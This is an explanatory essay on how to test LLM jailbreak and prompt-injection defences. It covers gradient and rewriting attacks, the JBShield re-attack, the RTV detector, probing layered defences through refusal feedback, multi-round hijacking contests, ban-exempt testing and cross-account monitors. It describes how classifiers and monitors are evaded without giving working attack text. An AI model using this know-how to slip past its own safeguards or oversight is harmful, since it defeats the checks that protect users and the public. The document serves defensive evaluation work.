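An attacker can often get something close to white-box access without breaking into a system. GCG, a jailbreak method from 2023, uses a model's gradients to choose text to add to a forbidden request. Its inventors found that this text also worked on models whose internals they could not see, as Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield*. Attackers can therefore compute the text on a model they have downloaded, then send it to the model they want to attack.

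Attacks usually weaken when they are transferred from one model to another. In the thermometer case, images made against another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack designed for the defence cut it to 30%. The loss is probably smaller when the two models are closely related. A company that builds its product on a published model has therefore given attackers most of what they need to practise, even if it keeps its own changes secret. The same applies to off-the-shelf defences. Of the four injection classifiers that Nasr and colleagues broke, only Google's Model Armor was proprietary.

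When a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker has white-box access. The realism objection then supports white-box testing, and even stronger tests, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the system prompt, run it without a classifier and retrain it. Derya and Sunar cite research on 13 open chat models which found that a small change to a model's internal states could disable its refusals and leave its general abilities intact. Testers who may only send text to an open model can therefore do less than its real attackers. Classifiers and account bans protect a company's hosted service, but they don't restrict someone running a private copy.

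### JBShield, attacked again

The case of JBShield shows how these considerations interact. JBShield is a jailbreak defence from 2025 that reads a model's internal states while the model processes a prompt. From these it calculates two scores, a "toxic" score that is high for harmful requests and a "jailbreak" score that is high for prompts resembling known jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only when both are high:

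flag if toxic score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂

A second component then adjusts the model's internal states to push it towards a safe reply.

*JBShield* (2025) reports tests against three kinds of adaptive attack, with 50 jailbreak prompts for each model, and claims "exceptional robustness" against all of them. One was a version of GCG that aimed to change both scores, and it had a 0% success rate on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The paper did not describe this attack in enough detail for Derya and Sunar to repeat the test, and they could find no public code for it, so they wrote their own.

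The attacker had white-box access to Llama 3 8B and to JBShield, including JBShield's thresholds. The attacker could add text only at the end of a forbidden request and had up to 600 steps to improve it. An attack succeeded if JBShield did not flag the prompt and an automated judge rated the reply unsafe. The test used 100 requests from HarmBench.

| What the attack aimed at | Requests for which it produced an attempt | Reported success rate | Successes out of 100 requests |
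| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's refusals only | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| JBShield's scores only (best version) | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Refusals and the toxic score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |
| The same, with JBShield's second component on | 88 | 30.7% | 27 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Derya and Sunar report success as a share of the requests for which their program produced an attempt, which makes the combined attack look slightly better than the attack on the scores alone. Over all 100 requests, the two attacks succeeded equally often. By either count, the original 0% greatly underestimated what a white-box attacker could do. The combined attack's success rate averaged 46.2% across five settings.

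The fault was in the rule for combining the scores. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are above their thresholds. In the successful combined attack, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every prompt, but the toxic score fell below its own. Derya and Sunar then repeated the attack on JBShield set up with different numbers of example prompts. It succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time, so the weakness was not specific to one set-up.

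A company that uses JBShield on a hosted copy of Llama would also want to know whether attackers could prepare an attack on their own version of JBShield and then use it on the company's. They could download Llama and build that version themselves, but they would not have the company's example prompts or thresholds. Derya and Sunar ran a new attack against each version, so their results don't show whether an attack on one version would work on another. The results are strong evidence against JBShield as a method, but weaker evidence about how often an outsider would beat a particular installation.

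### The proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar propose a new defence, Representation Trajectory Verification or RTV, which looks at more of the model's internal states. At three depths in the model, and for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, it measures how closely the internal state matches a pattern linked to refusal. This gives fifteen figures per prompt. RTV compares them with the figures for typical prompts using a standard measure of how unusual something is:

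d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here f(x) is the list of fifteen figures for prompt x, μ is the average list for one type of prompt, and Σ records how much the figures vary and how they vary together. RTV calculates this distance from both typical harmless prompts and typical harmful ones, and flags the prompt if even the smaller distance is too large, meaning that the prompt resembles neither type. It lets an openly harmful request through, since the model should refuse that by itself. In the tests, harmless and harmful prompts both had a median distance of 2.7, while the prompts that had beaten JBShield had a median of 7.1.

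RTV caught all 164 attack prompts when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, and 133 when it was set for 1%. Even a 1% rate would produce a lot of false alarms in a popular product.

The team then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, figures and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 steps per request, thirteen times as many as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar say this is because the attacker's two aims conflict. The attacker has to move the model's internal states away from the refusal pattern to stop it refusing, but keep them close to that pattern to look harmless to RTV.

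That is a much better result than JBShield's, and the defenders ran the right test. But they were testing their own defence, and there are signs that the attack could be stronger. They tried five settings for the balance between the attacker's two aims, on 20 trial requests, and the lowest worked best, so an even lower one might have done better. Most attempts used nearly all of their 600 steps, while successful ones took only 181 on average, so the thirteenfold increase in the attacker's effort comes mostly from failed attempts.

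RTV's results on older jailbreaks raise a more serious doubt. The team tested nine existing methods with 50 prompts each. RTV did at least as well as JBShield on six of them, although JBShield had been given examples from each method. On PAIR, in which one language model rewrites a request until another complies, RTV caught only 29 of the 50 prompts (58%). PAIR needs only black-box access, and nobody had adapted it to RTV.

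Some of those 21 missed prompts may not get a harmful reply from the model, but if more than about one in six do, PAIR has a higher success rate than the white-box attack. This would be the same impossible ordering that exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion". The likely cause is that the white-box attacker could only add text to the end of a request, while PAIR could rewrite all of it. So the 7% is a fair estimate for one kind of attack on one small model, but a poor guide to how RTV would perform against an ordinary user with a good rewriting program.

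### Which claims need white-box evidence

The attacker in a test should know whatever the attackers named in the claim could know, now or after a plausible leak. The attacker should always know the design, and should have the weights if they are public or if the claim doesn't limit who attacks. Testers can withhold a secret if the developer can replace it quickly and nobody can work it out from the outputs.

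| Claim | What the testers need |
| --- | --- |
| A model is safe to publish with its weights | The weights, and permission to alter the model and remove anything around it |
| A new kind of defence is robust, with no limit on the attacker | White-box access to the model and the defence, and the freedom to use any black-box attack as well |
| A hosted product built from public parts resists outsiders | Those parts in full and the overall design, but not the company's replaceable secrets |
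| A closed product resists skilled outsiders | The design, ordinary access to the product and any other models they want to practise on |
| A filter reduces casual misuse | An up-to-date collection of public jailbreaks |

A successful white-box attack does not refute a claim in the last two rows, because white-box access is outside the threat model. The developer should still check whether the attack works from outside, starting by sending the finished text through an ordinary account. If it works there, the claim is refuted, whatever access the tester had when preparing the attack.

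A failed white-box attack is weaker evidence that a defence works than it seems, unless the testers also ran the best black-box attacks and found that these did no better. If the black-box attacks did better, readers should use their higher success rate.

Some closed products should undergo white-box tests even though their developers claim only that their defences stop outsiders. If a single successful attack could contribute to mass deaths, the developer has to consider that an employee might leak the weights or a foreign government might steal them. The developer already has the access needed for such a test and can give it to an outside auditor. A developer that plans to publish the weights later should run the test first, because it cannot take them back.

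## What the attacker learns from each attempt

An attacker who gets no feedback is no more likely to succeed on the thousandth attempt than on the first. Even an attacker who has read a classifier's full design can only guess which wording will pass if they never see its verdicts. Someone who knows nothing about the classifier can still improve if they can tell a better attempt from a worse one. The search attack beat MELON on most scenarios this way, without any information about it.

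### What a refusal gives away

Suppose the maker of Tansy, the hypothetical chatbot, is deciding what to show a user whose message it has stopped.

| What Tansy returns | What an attacker can tell | What an honest user can tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harm score for each message | Whether a small change helped, even if Tansy blocked both versions | How close a harmless message came to the limit |
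| A written refusal | How the model understood the request and what it objected to | What to leave out or explain |
| "Blocked", with the name of the layer | Which layers the attempt got past | Whether the trouble was the question or the answer |
| "Blocked" alone | Whether the attempt got through | That something went wrong |

Scores help an attacker most, and Nasr and colleagues had access to them for all four injection classifiers they attacked. A written refusal is less precise, but another language model can use it to write a new attempt.

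A layered defence is easier to break if the attacker can see which layer blocked each attempt, because the attacker can then work on one layer at a time. Similarly, a combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but a thief needs at most 30 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit. FAR.AI, a research organisation, built a layered defence and found that attacks succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt, compared with 33% for attacks prepared on a different system. The attacker in the second case got no feedback from the target at all, so hiding only the layer's name would probably lower the success rate by less than the difference between those figures.

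A product can also reveal by accident which layer stopped an attempt. If a reply breaks off halfway, the user knows that the message itself got through. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers who build on its models, some customers may receive an error in the middle of a reply.

Attacks are harder when the attacker learns only whether each query was blocked, but they are still possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports an automated attack that beat two leading deployed classifiers, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, using only that information.

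### One round against fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measures what an attacker gains by seeing the model's replies and trying again. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios. In each one, a model does a job, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls one piece of the text the model reads. A program checks the output for a specific failure, such as a high security score for the attacker's company. Eleven scenarios involve prompt injection, six involve leaks of private data, and the other four cover unsafe output, software supply chains and hidden instructions.

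Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the checking program's findings. The defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

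| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The full paper also reports a broader check, which counts forbidden text anywhere in the output and raises the overall rate from 11.4% to 16.1%. The rate was still rising when the contests ended, and by any of these measures, all three models would have looked almost perfect in a test that stopped after one round.

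Results varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In one scenario, where the model had to protect a previous user's password, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 contests and each of the other models in 1. In another, where a forged update raised a paper's review scores, they beat Gemini in 8 of 15 and the others in none. Larger repeats confirmed both patterns. Attackers had no successes in six scenarios.

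### Feedback or just more tries?

Fifteen rounds give an attacker more feedback than one round, but also more chances to be lucky. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in T tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

At the first round's success rate of 0.3%, fifteen blind tries would succeed about 5% of the time, less than half the rate the attackers achieved. But the first-round rate is based on only three successes, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.9%. Blind repetition would then succeed 13% of the time, which would explain the whole rise.

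Jain and colleagues therefore ran a more direct comparison on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same 15 tries but no record of earlier rounds won none of 36. Opus won 11 of the 13 and GPT-5.4 won two, although each attacked in half the contests. The value of feedback seems to depend heavily on how well the attacker can use it.

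This is good evidence that the record helped, but it doesn't show which part of the record did. An attacker that can't see its past attempts may write much the same text fifteen times. A fairer test of feedback alone would show both attackers their past attempts but show only one of them the replies. The benchmark also doesn't compare scores, refusals and bare verdicts.

By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes classifiers that read a model's internal states, tested an automated attacker over ten turns and found that repeating the first turn independently worked better than adapting, probably because first attempts were already good. The attacker's success rate on a single turn was about 20% before the team improved it. At that rate, ten independent tries have an 89% chance of at least one success, which leaves little for feedback to add. In the contests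 between Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, first attempts almost never worked, so an attacker had much more to gain by learning.

The newest results fit this explanation. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Here too the attacker had more tries as well as more feedback. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded much less often when the attacker wanted it to change something in an application (8%) than when the goal was only to influence its answer (41%).

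Jain and colleagues also tested how well attacks transfer between models by replaying 62 successful series of attempts three times against each of three models. The series worked in 67% of trials against the model they were developed on, but in only 12% against the other two. The one large exception was that attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, so practising on one developer's model can help outsiders attack a rival's.

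A defender can also learn from the exchange. In a further test on three scenarios, Opus as attacker won 57% of contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and 31% when it did. When the attacker's instructions were written for a defender with memory, it won only 15%. The 31% is the safer estimate of what such a defender can withstand, since a real attacker would use whichever instructions worked better. Real attackers can also start a new conversation or open another account, and the defender's memory then helps only if the provider links the new one to the old.

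### Should test accounts be exempt from bans?

In a footnote, UK AISI says that it developed and ran its attack on accounts that were not subject to bans, and that the repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. To use invented rates, if a classifier flagged one query in ten and the provider banned an account after 100 flags, an attacker who needed 660,000 queries would go through 660 accounts. A reader might therefore doubt that an ordinary customer could carry out the attack.

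The argument for exempting testers from bans is that it isolates the classifier. Bans would interrupt the testers' search and, as Clymer and colleagues point out, make the results more volatile. A test that ends with a ban on the first afternoon shows that the provider caught one attacker once, but it reveals little about how many weaknesses the classifier has. An attacker with a second account could go on to find them. Finding a universal jailbreak may also take far more queries than using it. The institute's jailbreaks worked on harmful questions that it had not used to develop them, so someone who obtained a finished one could try it from a new account with no history of flags.

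The argument against exempting attackers from penalties for failed attempts is that an attacker who needs feedback has to fail many times, and the exemption removes the consequences. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on attacks against machine learning, objects that researchers often count every query equally. In practice, a query that sets off the defence can lead to rate limits, a block or an investigation by a person. Attacks designed for stealth still needed a few hundred such queries, which the critique considers plenty to alert a defender.

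An exempt test does not measure the restrictions that OpenAI places on ordinary accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may first delay a suspicious user's replies while it runs more checks. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. An exempt test also leaves out monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries, which the institute itself recommends. The result is therefore strong evidence that these classifiers were not enough by themselves, but only weak evidence about how well the whole service would have resisted the attack.

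Clymer and colleagues try to get both measurements from one design with their time penalty for bans:

total time = time spent searching + (number of bans × time to regain access)

If a tester needs 40 hours to jailbreak Tansy and would have been banned 12 times, and regaining access takes five hours each time, the total is 100 hours. Adding the time for bans gives testers a reason to avoid being flagged, as a real attacker would. Experts may have to estimate some of the time needed to regain access, because some ways of getting a new account are illegal and testers cannot try them.

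But the formula counts a ban only as a delay. It therefore overstates the effect of enforcement on an attacker who opens twenty accounts in advance and loses them one by one, and understates the effect on someone who gives up after a warning or whom the provider reports to the police. Measuring how quickly the provider notices an attack and how it responds requires a test with enforcement switched on.

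Developers should therefore report both results for the same attack:

- on exempt accounts, how often the attack succeeded, how many queries it took, how many of those the classifier flagged, and when the first ban would have come
- on ordinary accounts, how far the attack got before the provider acted, what the provider did, and how much time and money a new account cost

If the attack succeeds on exempt accounts and fails on ordinary ones, the product's safety depends on enforcement, so it matters how easily a banned user can return. If it fails on exempt accounts despite a serious effort, much of the protection comes from the classifier. UK AISI's disclosure, a single footnote, gives much of the result for exempt accounts but only a prediction for ordinary ones. Even so, readers can learn more from it about what the provider could have done to the attacker than from most published attack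 success rates.

### Giving away less, and watching more

A provider can make its refusals less informative by using the same message for every layer and by holding back a reply until all the checks have finished, so that nobody sees it break off halfway. OpenAI's delayed replies have this effect, since a user whose request fails the check sees no text. Honest users then have to wait, and they don't learn what went wrong. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises them to narrow the request, explain the outcome they want and contact support if the blocks continue. A researcher with a legitimate question about a virus may need several attempts to find out what triggers the block, and those attempts can look much like an attack to a classifier.

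A provider could also swap in a weaker model without saying so, which would leave an attacker unsure whether the attempt had failed. In early 2026 OpenAI sent some suspicious requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* shows that the company named the replacement in request logs and was adding notices for users. This openness seems right, because programmers who unknowingly received worse code would have had good reason to complain, but it also lets an attacker know that the request triggered a check.

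A defender can avoid this problem by watching for patterns across many queries, which exposes the attacker's search without changing the refusal. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model read the group together. In simulated traffic, it caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a monitor that reads each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months attacking it. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. Its advantage over reading conversations separately shrank as harmless traffic grew, and large providers handle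 far more traffic than the simulation did.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines monitoring across accounts for a different abuse, in which a rival collects a model's answers to train a copy. It reports that a monitor that looked across accounts caught some campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, while monitors that judged each account by itself caught essentially none. The paper also argues that no monitor can detect a campaign from its queries alone if they follow the same pattern as ordinary traffic. A jailbreak search is probably harder to disguise, because it keeps returning to forbidden subjects.

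Acting on what a monitor finds can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for all kinds of violations (Anthropic, 2026). It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about one for every thirty appeals. Only a small fraction of banned users appealed, so these figures don't show how many bans were mistaken. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, so even a very low error rate would affect thousands of people. OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organisation's access to the cyber models because of one suspicious user, unless the organisation labels each user's requests with a separate identifier.

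Comparing queries also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep them. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. For these customers, it adds checks that can block individual requests, and it can still limit access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. Honest users at those firms keep their privacy but may have more requests blocked, and an attacker there can see which requests the extra checks stopped.

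## How much effort the attacker may spend

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that the time needed to jailbreak some leading models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though every system in the tests was still jailbroken. An evaluator who asks only whether a defence can be broken, and not how much work it takes, would miss this 42-fold improvement.

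Evaluators of the first kind put no limit on effort, as in the study of twelve published defences. This suits a developer who claims that a defence stops everybody, or a product where one success could kill thousands of people. But attackers with unlimited effort nearly always succeed, so the result rarely helps a buyer choose between products. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are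 getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

Evaluators of the second kind measure the time, money and skill that a break takes, then ask which attackers would make that effort. A thief who expects to make $200 by hijacking a shopping agent won't spend $1,000 to do it. A defence that costs $1,000 to break is therefore good enough against such thieves, but it may not stop a group planning a mass poisoning.

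### More attempts at the same rate

The cheapest way to spend more effort is to try again. For a 1% chance per independent attempt, the earlier formula for blind repetition gives, over 100 attempts,

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that every target is equally weak. Suppose instead that half the targets never fall and the other half fall to 2% of attempts. The average per attempt is still 1%, but the share of targets that fall within 100 attempts is only

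½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

| Attempts per target | All targets fall 1% of the time | Half never fall, half fall 2% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

A test that stops at ten attempts can hardly distinguish these two cases, although half the targets in the second case are completely safe. For a given average success rate per attempt, independent attempts break the most targets when all targets are equally weak, so the first formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats the same attack. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can exceed that limit, as the attackers in Jain and colleagues' contests apparently did.

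An early government test showed both effects. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes attacks on agents that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did simulated tasks in AgentDojo. CAISI tested five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some must have failed almost every time.

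CAISI and the UK institute's red team also wrote new attacks using some of the office tasks in AgentDojo, then tested them on other office tasks. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, against 11% for the best existing attack. They also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging, although they weren't designed for those settings. The two experiments used different tasks, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the larger gain came from writing better attacks, and a budget that counts only attempts doesn't include that work.

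### What developers report by number of attempts

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests it went through. Some cards now give success rates for several numbers of attempts. The table compares these rates with the highest rate that simple repetition could produce, calculated from each single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Upper limit for simple repetition |
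| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

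The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also gives 33.6% after ten attempts. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and the last three rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (July 2026). Gray Swan is a security company that runs attack competitions and builds tests from them. In every row the result is below the upper limit, as expected if some targets are harder than others. Readers therefore can't work out the rates for repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate alone.

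The newer Gray Swan benchmark is also an easier test than "15 attempts" suggests. It uses 1,130 finished attack texts from a competition, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker who makes 15 attempts tries 15 of these texts, without using the results of earlier attempts to write later ones. The benchmark is useful for comparing models because they all face the same texts, but by the standard that Carlini and colleagues set, it is a repeated static test.

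Anthropic's own adaptive tests allow up to 200 attempts per scenario, and the card reports success rates both per attempt and per scenario. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, with its reasoning mode on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded. All the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. The result is reassuring for customers whose work resembles the other 13 scenarios, but those whose work resembles the vulnerable one should expect an attacker to get through within a few dozen tries.

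The two rates can move in opposite directions. In the coding test, Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming text for planted instructions, to its Mythos 5 model. The rate per attempt fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. That is probably chance, but a developer could honestly report either figure alone, and the choice would determine whether the probes seemed to help or hurt.

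Anthropic calls its threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and makes many attempts, and most real attackers can do neither. That description is fair for the computer-use test. In the coding test, however, the attacking program practised on earlier models before the team used it against the new ones, so the test may understate what an attacker could do after practising on Opus 5 itself.

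Other developers publish less. According to VentureBeat's comparison of 2026 safety documents, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single injection score, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI reported that its attacking program, GPT-Red, succeeded in 0.05% of its direct prompt injection attempts against the later GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). At that rate, 1,000 attempts on each target could break anything from almost none of the targets to 39% of them. The 0.05% also measures resistance to a program whose attacks OpenAI had used to train its models. In the Gray Swan benchmark, which uses other people's attacks hidden in outside material, the success rate for one attempt against the same model was about 60 times higher.

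The number of attempts can also vary within one source. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, ranks defences against chemical and biological misuse by the chance of a break within one attempt, but its prompt-injection results allow 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports injection rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. The tracker gives another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, 5.7% for chemical misuse. The two Google figures cannot be compared directly to judge whether Google defends better against injections than against misuse, because attackers had 15 times as many attempts in the injection test. iAfrica adds that the misuse defences weaken under sustained pressure, which a rate for one attempt cannot show.

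Tests that allow many attempts are not always available for comparison over time. Until mid-2026, Anthropic used an older Gray Swan benchmark called ART and reported results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. It retired ART because recent Claude models had scored at or near the maximum, which made them hard to tell apart. The replacement has more realistic scenarios, but Anthropic reports results for it only up to 15 attempts.

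### When every attempt fails

The earlier rule that 300 independent failures put the success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, comes from the same arithmetic. At a true rate of 1%, all 300 attempts would fail just under 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For n failed attempts, the limit on the true rate r is roughly

r < 3 ÷ n

Choosing n is difficult. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent with its strongest safeguards on, attacking it ten times in each of 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts count separately, the success rate is below about 0.2%. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count scenarios, which raises the limit to 2.3%. The same test without safeguards suggests that they do. In the reasoning mode, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If those successes had fallen at random, about 40 scenarios would have had at least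 one, but only 11 did.

So the result is consistent with one scenario in about 43 being weak. It also applies only to scenarios and attackers like Anthropic's. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes well beyond this, even with the word "may".

Even a much larger run of failures can support only a narrow conclusion. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, which, taken at face value, puts the success rate below 0.05%. But Anthropic's attacker had hijacked the same model in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each and the model had no extra safeguards. The email challenge had one target, with explicit rules against revealing secrets, and many of the emails must have repeated the same few ideas.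 The 6,000 failures are good evidence that casual attackers would struggle to get that secret by email, but almost no evidence of how the model would fare against a specialist attacking it through a screen.

### What a break costs

*Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026) objects that a success rate gives "how often" but "not at what cost". The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort, because ten thousand automated queries may cost less than an afternoon of an expert's time.

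*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok's weakest field at $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that finding one for either model costs more than $14,200.

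That conclusion is a little too strong. The reasoning about failed attempts also applies to dollars, so if the search cost $14,200 and found nothing, we can be 95% confident only that the average cost exceeds about a third of that sum, or $4,700. This is still at least 17 times the cost for Gemini. FAR.AI rightly calls its standard a minimum, because someone who invents a new technique might find a jailbreak for much less.

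The same test shows how much an attacker's skill matters. Of the 1,500 attacks on each model, a program assembled 1,000 at random and experts guided the other 500. On Grok, 63 of the random attacks (6%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) produced universal jailbreaks. On Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. An estimate of effort based on expert attacks would therefore be too low for a novice working alone, although a novice who can copy an expert's jailbreak needs almost no effort.

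### From hours of testing to expected harm

A developer that knows a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find must still judge whether the product is safe to release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises one way to use the first fact to make that judgement, which Clymer and colleagues set out in full. They use it to build a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer first sets a limit on the harm it will accept, such as an expected number of deaths a year, and then tries to show that the product stays below that limit.

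Experts first list the requests that someone pursuing one kind of harm would need to make. Testers then work through the list in any order, trying to get answers past the defence. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be with no defence). This gives a curve for each tester of requests answered against hours spent. The developer adds the time lost to bans, combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

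Next, experts estimate what the attackers would do. They need the number of serious attempts a year (a), the damage from a success (D), how long people persist before they give up, and the chance of success after t hours of work, p(t). Then

expected harm per year = a × D × (average of p(t) over everyone who tries)

The developer calculates this with no assistant available and again with the defended assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds, which the paper calls uplift. The testers' curves come in at one point only, where the defence slows the attacker down:

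chance with the defence after t + E hours = chance without the defence after t hours

Here E is the time an attacker spends on jailbreaks to get the answers that an undefended assistant would have given during those t hours.

Suppose 100 people a year try to use Tansy, the hypothetical chatbot, to make a dangerous chemical. They need 200 hours of jailbreaking to get the help that an undefended Tansy would give in 100 hours, and 700 hours to get the help it would give in 300. All the numbers in this example are invented.

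| Hours before giving up | People | Chance without Tansy | Chance with undefended Tansy | Chance with defended Tansy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 300 | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.45 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

An undefended Tansy adds 3.65 successes a year and a defended one adds 0.35, so the defence removes about 90% of the added harm. A test of only whether anyone could break Tansy would have shown that everyone who persisted got through. Whether 0.35 successes a year is acceptable depends on D. For a nerve agent, that rate would be far too high.

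Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs and say some of its assumptions are false. They hope to make up for this by choosing cautious values, which works better for some assumptions than for others.

One assumption is that the testers are at least as good as the attackers. The developer in the paper hires people with a record of breaking defences, pays them bonuses for success, drops those who do badly and excludes anyone with shares in the company. Judging by FAR.AI's figures, such testers will probably outdo most novices by a wide margin, so the assumption is cautious for the typical attacker. It is less cautious for a product with millions of users, because the most inventive of them may find something that a few dozen contractors missed. The argument also assumes that the assistant could help only novices do great harm, and a developer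 would have to prove separately that it couldn't help well-funded groups do so.

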